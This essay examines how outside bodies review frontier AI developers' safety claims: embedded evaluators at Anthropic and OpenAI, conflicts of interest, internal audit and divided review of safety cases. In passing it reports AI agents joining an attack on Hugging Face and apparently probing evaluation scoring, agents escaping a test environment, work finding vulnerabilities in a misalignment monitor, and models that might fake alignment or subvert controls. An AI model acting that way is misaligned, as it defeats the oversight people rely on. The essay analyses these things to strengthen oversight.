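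California legislators have proposed regulating the reviewers. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI systems, and would give certified developers some protection in lawsuits. This arrangement could pay for a permanent staff of experts who work for neither the state nor a developer. But certifiers would also compete for customers, and one known for strictness might lose them, as an honest auditor in Gujarat could. Because certification would weaken an injured person's claim in court, a careless certifier could leave the public worse off than having no certifier.

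AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would let people report auditors' misconduct. A public record of complaints would help developers and regulators avoid the worst auditors, but would do less to help them find the best. A poor review of a safety case may look convincing for years, and a client with a favourable verdict has little reason to complain.

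## Outside evaluators placed inside the company

The outsiders who reviewed Anthropic's and DeepMind's documents could not search the companies' records. To close that gap, developers have begun to embed outside evaluators, so that they can learn what employees know without being on the company's payroll, holding its shares or reporting to its managers.

### Six days at OpenAI

The inquiry into the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed how hard this is on a short visit. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits, to find out what its AI agents had done. According to METR's August report, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Three people dividing these among themselves and doing nothing but reading for six eight-hour days would have about seven seconds for each item.

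The investigators therefore had other AI agents do much of the reading. Mother Jones quotes the investigators as acknowledging that these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

An investigator can check a sample by hand, but this catches common mistakes better than rare ones. Suppose the AI agents misjudged 1 per cent of the 70,000 items, or 700. An investigator who rereads 300 items at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 700. If the agents misjudged only ten items, the chance of finding any drops to about 4 per cent, even though one of the ten might be the message that explains the attack.

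Mother Jones reasonably considered the study incomplete. Even so, the investigators learned things that an outsider with only OpenAI's public statements could not have learned. They reported that about 700 agents had joined the attack and seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked.

More time and a narrower question seem to help. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents for misalignment. They found several new vulnerabilities.

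### METR's team at Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give embedded evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. On 15 October the company announced that a team from METR had started. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to read the unpublished material and publish their conclusions, with evidence.

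Anthropic requires evaluators to have expertise and independence. They should know how tests of frontier models go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. They should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

Anthropic has given six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story on NDTV. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

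Excluding architecture could matter more than it seems, because much of the argument that a model is not secretly misbehaving depends on people being able to read its written reasoning. A new design that let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down would weaken that argument, and METR can't examine the design. METR could still notice the effects in its tests, but it might not know what to test for.

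Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material. These terms are firmer than the informal understanding behind METR's 2025 review. They also seem to be a recent concession, since Reuters had reported earlier the same week that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

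Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

- In the first, evaluators investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish.
- In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge.
- In the third, they have access similar to an employee's and similar publication rights to the second tier. Only METR is in this tier so far.

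SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. A new evaluator probably should start with less access to information about dangerous weapons. But SecureBio has to write a review that needs Anthropic's approval while hoping Anthropic will promote it. Anthropic could remove much of this pressure by giving first-tier evaluators the right to publish from the start, since it can redact sensitive material without controlling the whole text.

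METR has shown it will publish uncomfortable findings about Anthropic. In November it released an assessment of how much the company's use of AI speeds up its research. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the concern that followed about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI on its own. METR had already been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for about a year, so the assessment can't be credited entirely to the new access.

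### Accenture's two relationships with Anthropic

On 18 September, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes trying to make the models misbehave, testing their safeguards and assessing whether the models act as Anthropic intends. Anthropic described the access as "comparable to an employee's", according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. But in October, Anthropic said that its partnerships other than METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

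Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic said it is paying because the work is urgent, and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

Accenture and Anthropic also do other business together. In December 2025 they announced a joint business group, a plan to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude, and plans to develop and market products together. Accenture therefore earns money by persuading its clients to adopt the model that its evaluators are supposed to criticise. If Faculty found a serious flaw in Claude the month before another part of Accenture was due to sign a large contract to install it, Accenture's own managers would have a reason to want a mild report,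 even without pressure from Anthropic.

Accenture does have relevant expertise. It has seen how banks, hospitals and governments use AI models, which most specialist evaluators haven't. It also has enough staff to supply a large team, and it plans to work with other developers. Anthropic might get the most from Accenture by having it look for problems that Anthropic wants to fix and leaving public verdicts to organisations that don't sell Claude.

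On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter about embedded evaluators. They wanted at least three guarantees of independence: a frontier AI company would not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant commercial business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. Accenture appears to fail the second condition.

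### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman matched Amodei's promise in September. Later that month OpenAI published principles for outside assessors, written by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with external safety experts. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) lists independent assessment of safety cases as the first of four areas. Assessors would check whether the evidence holds up, whether staff followed the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewards deception. Several organisations would divide the work according to their expertise. The developer would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

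On 16 November OpenAI announced a first phase with four organisations, each of which has its own task and terms.

Apollo Research has sent six people for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes their goal as finding out whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that control them. OpenAI's text, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes it, sets out four claims for Apollo to assess:

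1. Training did not encourage subversion.
2. Strong tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Any reasoning behind it would be detectable.

These claims would fit easily into a safety case, and they depend on one another. If the fourth claim is false, the evidence for the second and third is much weaker, because a model could have planned subversion during tests or internal use without anyone noticing. Apollo would therefore benefit from examining the fourth claim early, even though OpenAI lists it last.

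METR is to study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can sample versions of the model saved at different points in training, and read records of the model's work and of what the monitors caught. METR sets its own priorities, but only within the run that OpenAI selected and the access the two have agreed. OpenAI acknowledged that this is less than METR had asked for in its October proposal. A second METR assessment would test OpenAI's monitors again.

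*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can also read selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents. Transluce says this access "is not comparable" to an employee's. The two organisations plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

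Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and that seems right. The Frontier Model Forum's advice implies that Goodfire should not later count as an independent reviewer of those training runs.

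The table compares the three arrangements with the most detailed public terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Team and time** | Six people, ongoing | Six people for four months | On-site staff for six weeks |
| **Subject** | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models could subvert controls, and whether anyone would notice | Quality of the company's alignment tests |
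| **Access** | Similar to internal risk assessment teams, with three exclusions | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents |
| **Publication** | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can question publicly | Two reports; redactions of confidential information; limits on using what employees say | Own report; redactions; no results from internal-only models |

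### Talking to employees

Anthropic's staff can talk to METR much as they would to a colleague, while OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo can talk to. If anyone else contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to NPR. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list.

Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish the fact independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week during training. Apollo could look for a gap in the monitor's records and publish that finding. If the records are outside its agreed access, it would need OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

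A rule like this is reasonable because employees can be mistaken, and a rumour in a published report would be hard to correct. But the rule about unapproved contacts could silence the people an embedded evaluator most needs to hear from, because an employee who is afraid to raise a concern with managers is unlikely to raise it with an outsider who must first tell those managers.

In the earlier model of catching a flaw, private sharing raised the chance of a catch from 0.68 to about 0.77. If fear of exposure cuts the proportion of withheld flaws that the insider shares from a half to a tenth, the chance falls to about 0.70, and the evaluator's presence inside the company loses most of that benefit. These numbers are still invented, but if they are roughly right, private conversations may be more useful than another database.

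### Money and conflicts of interest

Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. METR takes no compensation for assessing risks, but companies have given it access to models and free use of them, which it also uses for research and engineering. A developer angry about a report could still hurt METR a little by withdrawing these benefits. A year earlier, OpenAI's policy was to offer payment to all its outside assessors. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) adds that some declined and that payment never depended on the results.

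Developers check evaluators for conflicts too. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's embedded team, and can screen them for conflicts of interest and for security or confidentiality problems. Its protocols for the first phase also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which normally require a gap between working for a company and reviewing it. These checks are useful, but they could also let a company reject a reviewer who is known to be difficult. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI declined. Assessors could also publish how many of their proposed team members the company rejected.

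An evaluator's financial ties to AI companies are easier to check than its staff's friendships with people who work there. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. He argues that METR might have to withdraw if it followed the rules for financial auditors, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has also questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives.

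That reply addresses money, but much of the criticism is about friendship. Excluding METR entirely for that reason would be a serious loss, since so few others have the necessary skills. METR could instead keep anyone with a close personal tie to Anthropic off the embedded team and have people without such ties write the verdict. Financial audit firms usually handle a partner's conflict of interest similarly, by assigning someone else.

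### Does OpenAI have a veto?

Under OpenAI's 2025 terms, assessors had to submit publications for its written approval, and anything they learned from an unreleased model counted as confidential.

The new terms are less restrictive. According to Apollo's statement, OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce has editorial control over its report. Neither organisation says that OpenAI can change or reject a conclusion.

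OpenAI can still keep important facts from the public, most obviously through the rule that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce could therefore publish a favourable report on the released models even if it had found that the next model, still internal, deceived people far more often.

Transluce has a partial remedy, because OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive its complete findings. The committee could act on a result that the public never sees, and would get information that management had not selected. But if the committee did nothing, outsiders could not tell whether it had read a reassuring report or ignored an alarming one. Transluce can also take disputes about access and redactions to the committee, so the executives are not its only route of appeal.

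Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI over copyright, argues that a truly independent investigation would not give the company the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. This objection is stronger than the one about a veto, because a company that picks the training run, models and employees has less need to censor the report.

### Narrow scope and small teams

Most critics of OpenAI's programme compare it with the employee-like access Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages on Slack. Employees use Slack to complain and to ask one another about odd results, so an evaluator who reads it can learn which problems worry them before anyone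 writes a formal document.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. Ahmad said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims in question. Both replies are reasonable for a pilot. OpenAI also has reason to be careful about who can log in, because its own agents have just escaped from a test environment. But Altman didn't promise a pilot, and Mowshowitz notes that the announcement cited the White House accord and left out the September pledge. He is glad the programme exists and considers the four organisations good choices, but he doesn't think the programme keeps the promise.

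A narrow scope is risky when nobody knows where the problem is. California sued OpenAI in the same week as the announcement. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. No court has tested the allegation yet. If it is even partly true, assessors who study one training run or one set of tests could miss most of the incidents, even if their work is excellent. METR's job at Anthropic explicitly includes incidents. The lawsuit may also make OpenAI's lawyers more nervous about letting employees speak freely to outsiders.

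METR's team at Anthropic has a broader scope, so its small size is more of a problem. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, doubts that six people can audit a frontier AI developer. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicts that they will use most of their capacity keeping up with internal documents and will leave something unreviewed. He would judge Anthropic by whether it adds evaluators as its models become more capable.

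Krell is probably right about auditing the whole company. But six people working full-time for a year would provide 72 person-months, about 18 times what the DeepMind review took. That is enough to examine several safety cases closely if the team doesn't also try to follow everything else. METR could protect its time by choosing a few claims that would change a release decision if they were false. It could also list in each report the areas it did not examine, so that readers would be less likely to take its silence about them as approval.

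Experts told Reuters they also worry about Anthropic and OpenAI choosing their own reviewers. Neither company has answered this concern as directly as it answered the one about access, though Anthropic plans to work with several evaluators at once and OpenAI says it wants a range of expertise. Having several evaluators would help if they could compare findings, but a company could still choose ones who all tend to be lenient.

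### The conditions that evaluators want

The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately, publish assessments promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on their access. For its study of unreleased models, METR also asked for access to code and infrastructure similar to what an employee studying such questions would have.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes close to meeting these conditions. OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo meets the openness condition, since Apollo can explain publicly what it could not see and how this affected its conclusions, but the arrangement seems to fall short on private interviews.

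Apollo calls the right to describe its own limits "meta-transparency" and regards it as essential. Transluce plans to describe its conditions according to AEF-1, a standard for minimum operating conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum. If every assessor used the same standard, readers could compare assessments across companies, and a developer that offered unusually poor terms would stand out.

Letting evaluators disclose the limits of their review asks little of a company. Disclosure doesn't give the evaluators any more evidence, but it makes a misleading endorsement harder, because the company can't easily advertise a favourable report that lists ten things the evaluators asked for and did not get. The report also needs to describe these limits in terms that an executive or journalist will understand. A sentence such as "we could not check whether the monitors were running" would help these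 readers more than a long appendix on access permissions.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks. But the examiners' authority comes from the law, so a bank that dislikes their questions can't remove them. Gyges points out that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Krell adds that large banks get teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of practice.

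Even with these advantages, examiners can come to defer to the banks they supervise. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had not done more to prevent it. In his 2009 *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision*, Beim described a culture in which supervisors deferred too much to banks and employees were reluctant to speak up. One person he interviewed reported seeing supervisors begin to identify with the banks within three weeks on the job.

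Beim relied on interviews at one regulator, and people who look back on a disaster may exaggerate the warning signs. His report can't show how often deference changed a decision. But the deference is troubling because it arose among examiners who had legal powers and government salaries and didn't need the bank's permission to return. An AI evaluator who hopes for a second assignment has more reason to defer. If evaluators can become deferential within three weeks, a short pilot doesn't offer much protection either.

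Rotation is the usual remedy, and banking offers some indirect evidence on it. Many state-chartered banks in the United States alternate between federal and state examiners on a fixed schedule. Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi used this arrangement in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) to compare how the two sets of examiners rated the same banks. Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating about twice as often as state examiners did. The economists attributed the difference mainly to state examiners' concern for the local economy and partly to their resources. They found no support for the idea that state examiners were more lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks.

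A change of examiner can change the verdict, and a fixed schedule prevents the bank from keeping the more lenient examiner. The study doesn't show that individual examiners become more lenient the longer they stay, or that replacing them with colleagues from the same agency would help. For AI, it supports alternating between organisations more than replacing one METR employee with another.

Rotation also takes time away from the review. If an evaluator needs three months to learn a developer's systems, that takes up a quarter of a one-year stay but only a twelfth of a three-year stay. A team of six could limit the loss by replacing two people each year, so that the four who already know the systems can teach the newcomers. The newcomers might also pick up the team's habits, so it would be sensible to have them write down their doubts about the safety case before the others brief them.

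Rotating evaluators limits the friendships they form with the company's staff, but does little to make them less dependent on the developer. Unless a regulator, a law or a long contract guarantees evaluators' access, the developer still decides whether to invite them back, and a new evaluator wants the next invitation as much as their predecessor did.

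## Dividing the review among several bodies

Embedded evaluators depend on the developer for their next invitation, and ethics boards depend on managers for information. A developer can limit the harm from these dependencies by splitting a safety case among several reviewers and giving each the questions they are best able to answer. It then has to decide who reviews what and make sure that every claim is assigned to someone.

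### The three lines model

Many large companies, especially in finance, divide risk management according to the three lines model. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies this model to AI developers. The first line is the people who build the product and must also manage its risks. At an AI company, these would be research leads and product managers, under an executive such as the chief scientific officer. The second line, usually a risk management team and the legal and compliance department, gives the first line specialist help but also monitors and challenges it. The third line, internal audit, is independent of management. It checks the work of the other two lines and reports to the board of directors.

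The chief risk officer therefore tells the board how large the company's risks are, and the chief audit executive, who heads internal audit, tells it how far to trust that assessment.

An AI company's safety team fits the model awkwardly, because it builds safeguards, as the first line does, and tests them, as the second does. Schuett notes that safety, ethics and policy teams rarely see risk management as their responsibility, and thinks companies should probably not give them second-line duties. But a risk team recruited from finance would struggle to challenge a claim about hacking exercises. Critics of the model have found the same weakness at banks, where risk teams often lacked the skill to question the traders and did not realise that they saw only what the traders showed them.

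Buhl and colleagues want different parts of a company to write, review and stress-test a safety case, and suggest using the three lines model to assign the work. In one plausible assignment, the people who built the AI system would write the case with the safety staff who designed the tests and safeguards. A risk team with its own technical staff, none of whom worked on the system, would review the draft. Internal audit would hire outsiders to attack the argument, and would check that the risk team had examined the evidence before approving the case.

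The model's popularity is poor evidence that it works. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75 per cent of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it, but Schuett found no good study of whether it reduces risk. There is some evidence that internal audit on its own helps, including studies that link it to better fraud prevention. However, fraud is a much more familiar problem than an AI system that hides its abilities.

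### Internal audit at an AI developer

Schuett later argued in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) that developers should adopt at least this part of the model. When he revised the article in 2024, he found no public sign that any frontier developer had done so. Gomez, Buick and colleagues work out the practical details in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025).

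The chief audit executive starts with a ranked list of the company's risks and traces how each could lead to harm. The steps at which the company could prevent or detect the harm become candidates for an audit. The executive then proposes a plan, usually for the next 12 months, and the board approves it. In an illustrative plan that includes the risk of cyberattacks, Gomez and colleagues allow 100 days for auditing the tests of hacking ability, 100 for the software that blocks dangerous answers and 80 for the company's response to incidents. If a day means one auditor's working day, the first audit would take longer than the whole outside review of DeepMind's safety case, which took about 78 such days.

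The audits can examine the model, the systems around it or the way the company makes decisions.

| Subject of the audit | Example | How fast findings go out of date | Cost | Suggested frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Do the tests reveal how well it can hack? | Fast | High: needs scarce AI specialists | More than once a year where risks are highest |
| The surrounding systems | Would the monitors catch an attacker? | More slowly | Medium: ordinary computer auditors can do much of it | Yearly, with continuous automated checks where possible |
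| Decision-making | Did the right people approve the release, with the right information? | Slowly | Low | Yearly |

Yearly audits are normal in other industries, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that developers release a major model about every 110 days. At that rate, an annual audit of a company's tests would cover one release and miss the next two or three. More frequent audits would keep the findings current but take up more time from the safety staff who answer the auditors' questions. When something unexpected happens, such as the discovery of a new way around the model's safeguards, the auditors can carry out a narrower review in six to eight weeks. Automated checks are faster still, but they also need to be audited.

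#### Staffing

A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm, or do both. Employees learn how the company really works, but outsiders may doubt their impartiality. If they come from the safety team, they also need a cooling-off period before they audit anything they helped to build. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, but it knows less about the company and may want to sell it other services.

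Gomez and colleagues prefer a mixture, in which the chief audit executive is an employee and brings in specialists for particular audits. The executive keeps control of the plan and can restrict the most sensitive material to employees. A developer can also change its arrangement over time. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced its internal audit completely in 2018, then moved to a mixed team, and by 2024 did most of the work itself.

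The mixture also helps with recruitment, since Schuett found few candidates who understood both AI and internal audit. But managers could still influence the auditors informally, for example by being slow to help the ones who ask awkward questions. The board would have to ask the chief audit executive about this without managers in the room.

#### Access

Internal auditors normally have a right to see everything they need. At an AI developer, that right could give many more people access to files that a thief could use to copy the model. Gomez and colleagues suggest dividing auditors into two tiers. Generalist auditors would read policies and personnel and financial records on the company's ordinary systems. Technical specialists could examine the model, records of attempts to misuse it and the results of dangerous-capability tests, but only in a "clean room", a computer system with no outside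 network and no way to copy anything out. The company could also limit how long the specialists have access and how many questions they may ask the model.

Auditors' access to evidence limits the conclusions they can honestly draw. They can learn what the company intends to do from its policies and organisation charts, what staff do in practice from interviews and incident records, and whether the safeguards work from technical records. The profession's standards distinguish "limited assurance" from "reasonable assurance", which requires enough evidence for a firm conclusion. An auditor who reads the rules for testing but none of the results should offer only limited assurance and tell the board why.

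### Can an auditor judge a technical argument?

The obvious objection to internal audit is that it checks whether procedures were followed, and a safety case can follow every procedure and still be wrong. An auditor can confirm that the testers ran all the planned hacking exercises, that a second person checked the scores and that the right executive signed the form. These checks don't show that the exercises predict real attacks. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge the problem and give the example of Equifax, a credit reporting company that had risk registers and rules for handling incidents. Its staff still left known security flaws unfixed, and hackers exploited them in 2017.

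The objection is correct about a generalist working alone. Auditing means comparing something with agreed criteria, and no agreed criteria exist for how closely a hacking exercise must resemble a real attack. Auditors can check a company against its own criteria, but if those are poor, a clean audit shows only that the company followed them.

Many things can go wrong in a safety case without anyone making a theoretical mistake. Staff may change the passing score after seeing the results, or cite a test that nobody finished. Anthropic was also mistaken about how it had trained Claude Opus 4, and an auditor could have found this error in the records once somebody had explained what to look for.

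The chief audit executive can also hire a specialist to judge the technical argument. Internal audit then provides access and a route to the board that bypasses the managers. This answers much of the objection, but not when the specialists share a false assumption. Directors may also read "the auditors found no problems" as "the model is safe", so the audit report should list the technical questions that the auditors did not try to answer and name whoever did.

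### Risk cases, single-claim experts and other proposals

A developer's safety case presents only one side. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) recommend that companies and regulators also review a "risk case", in effect putting the AI system on trial. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a third party could write the risk case for a regulator, to reduce confirmation bias. In the cyber example, the risk case might describe how a novice could use the model to break into a water company's computers and explain why the developer's tests would not have revealed this.

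The comparison with a trial is misleading about the burden of proof, because a court presumes the defendant innocent, while the reader of a safety case should presume the system unsafe. If a small team with three weeks and little access writes a weak risk case, an executive may treat the weakness as evidence that the system is safe. Whoever writes the risk case should therefore only have to find a serious gap in the developer's argument, without proving that a disaster is likely.

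Buhl and colleagues also propose that reviewers consult outside experts on single questions, such as whether they can reproduce a test result. This suits scarce specialists, who may have three days to spare but not three months. It works less well for assessing the argument as a whole. If seven experts are each 95 per cent sure of a different claim, and the claims are independent, the chance that all seven are true is only about 70 per cent. Every expert would give a reassuring answer, but none would have been asked to assess the roughly 30 per cent chance that at least one claim is false.

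Buhl and colleagues would have new review bodies advise first and decide later, and they describe a similar path for regulators. A regulator could begin by requiring developers to send it safety cases, which would give it practice in reviewing them, and expand its enforcement powers only if there were evidence that future models posed serious risk. The weakness of this approach inside a company is that nothing forces the company to let an advisory body start making decisions. A company that dislikes its advisers' conclusions can always say that they need more experience. It would be better to set a test in advance, such as finding most of the errors planted in three practice cases, and to have someone other than management mark it.

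Written review guidelines could save time and help inexperienced reviewers spot common mistakes. Regulators in other industries already publish them, and Clymer and colleagues propose starting with flexible guidelines and turning them into firm standards where appropriate. Developers would then know what to expect, but they would also learn to write their safety cases to suit the guidelines. The methods may also not be ready to standardise. Feakins and colleagues list the main research on safety cases for AI alignment and report that none of it had been through formal peer review. Guidelines should probably list questions for reviewers to ask without specifying what counts as a good answer.

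Koivula and Tlaie want frontier companies to pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they put at $10 million to $50 million for a top company in 2025. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. This would help with the antitrust concerns that can arise when competitors pool their money.

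The fund would stop a developer from rewarding a lenient evaluator with another contract. But the developer would still control access to its models, and could threaten to stop contributing if the scheme were voluntary. A developer that rents its computing power might have little capital spending to count. In Gujarat, auditors became more honest once a central pool paid them, but the researchers also assigned the auditors at random and rechecked their readings. An AI fund would probably need to do both.

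### An example: reviewing the cyber safety case

The scheme below is an illustration and does not describe any company's practice. It uses the cyber safety case from the beginning, in which a developer argues that its model can't give attackers serious help. That conclusion rests on two claims, quoted by Barrett and colleagues: that the model would not help attackers with conventional cyberattacks "in any realistic setting even absent safeguards", and that it "poses no risk of novel cyberattacks".

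The safety team writes the case. The company's risk team reviews the draft and returns it if anything is obviously missing, so that outsiders don't waste time on an incomplete case. Other reviewers then check the claims they are best qualified to assess.

| Claim | Reviewer | Method |
|---|---|---|
| The company has defined "unacceptable" risk sensibly, for the release it is planning | Board committee, with its own staff | Compares the objective and scope with the release plan |
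| The risk models include the attacks that matter | Outside security specialists, who write the risk case | List attackers, methods and targets before reading the developer's list |
| The hacking exercises predict real attacks | Another outside security specialist | Compares the exercises with records of real break-ins |
| The scores are right, and the testers tried hard to help the model succeed | Embedded evaluator | Reruns a random sample on a version without safeguards, and reads the discarded attempts |
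| Staff set the passing score before they saw the results | Internal audit | Compares dated records |
| The company would notice a novel attack and respond in time | Internal audit, with an incident specialist | Runs an unannounced drill |
| The claims, taken together, establish the conclusion | Outside safety engineer | Reads the whole argument and every reviewer's findings |

The safety engineer reviews the case last because some mistakes appear only in the argument as a whole. The developer supports its claim that there is "no risk" of novel attacks with evidence that it watches for them and has a plan to respond. Internal audit may find that the monitoring and the plan both work well. But a good response to an attack doesn't show that there is no risk of one, so the developer would have to weaken the claim or find better evidence. The auditors running the drill could easily overlook this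 because they were asked to assess the drill, not the claim.

#### When two reviewers disagree

Suppose untrained people using the model did worse on the exercises than a cybersecurity apprentice. A member of the risk team considers this strong evidence that the model can't help a real attacker. The outside specialist considers it weak evidence, because the exercises are puzzles, while many real break-ins begin with a stolen password.

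The two reviewers can find the source of their disagreement by writing down their estimates. In an invented example, both thought beforehand that there was a 20 per cent chance that the model was dangerous. They also agree that a harmless model would produce the low scores 90 per cent of the time. They disagree only about how often a dangerous model would produce them. The risk team's reviewer thinks 10 per cent of the time, and the specialist thinks 60 per cent.

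To update the odds, each multiplies them by the ratio of the two probabilities:

- Risk team's reviewer: 4 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 36, or a 2.7 per cent chance that the model can help.
- Outside specialist: 4 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 6, or a 14 per cent chance.

If the board holds back any model with more than a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous, the two estimates lead to opposite decisions. A majority vote among the reviewers would not help, since most of them know nothing about the question, and asking the more senior person to decide would be worse.

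The reviewers could instead agree on a test that bears on the point in dispute, such as having untrained people use the model to attack a realistic copy of a company's network. Suppose both reviewers expect those people to fail 95 per cent of the time if the model is harmless and 20 per cent of the time if it is dangerous, whatever the earlier scores were.

| Result of the new test | Risk team's reviewer | Outside specialist | Decision under the 5 per cent rule |
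|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet run | 2.7% | 14% | Disputed |
| The attackers fail | 0.6% | 3.4% | Release |
| The attackers succeed | 31% | 73% | Hold back |

Either result settles the decision, even though the reviewers still disagree about the exercises. Real disputes will often be harder to settle, because the reviewers may also disagree about what a new test would show.

If there is no time for the test, the claim should count as unsupported, because the developer has the burden of proof and has not convinced a competent reviewer. The board committee then receives both opinions in the reviewers' own words. The committee can delay the release, limit it to customers the company has vetted, or ask for a new argument based on safeguards. Internal audit checks that both reviewers saw the same records and that nobody edited the dissent out of the summary, but it doesn't rule on who is right.

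### Delay, and work that nobody does

Dividing a review takes time. Suppose the board committee needs a week to check the scope. Two outside security reviews and the embedded evaluator's tests then take three weeks each, internal audit takes two, the safety engineer takes another two, and the committee needs a final week to decide. One after another, these steps take 15 weeks, almost the whole interval between major releases. If the security reviewers, the evaluator and internal audit work at the same time, the total falls to seven weeks. Working in parallel also keeps them from copying one another's conclusions, but the safety team has to answer all their questions in the same three weeks.

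The delay may be worth its cost even to the company. Schuett points out that Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. But an executive whose rival is about to release a model will worry more about waiting than about a mistake that may never happen.

Dividing the review can also leave nobody feeling responsible. When a model causes harm, the safety team can say that the risk team approved the case, and the risk team can say that the auditors raised no objection. For this reason, Schuett advises against splitting ultimate responsibility for risk between executives. The same rule would suit a safety case, with one named executive answerable for the whole case however many people reviewed its parts.

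Reviewers may also make less effort because they assume that somebody else has checked. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reviewer working alone has a 60 per cent chance of noticing a flaw. Three such reviewers working independently would have a 94 per cent chance (1 − 0.4³). But if each made less effort because of the other two, and the individual chance fell to 20 per cent, together they would have only a 49 per cent chance (1 − 0.8³). The company would then have done better with one reviewer who knew that nobody else was checking. In this example, each of the three needs about a 26 per cent chance of noticing the flaw for the group to match that single reviewer.

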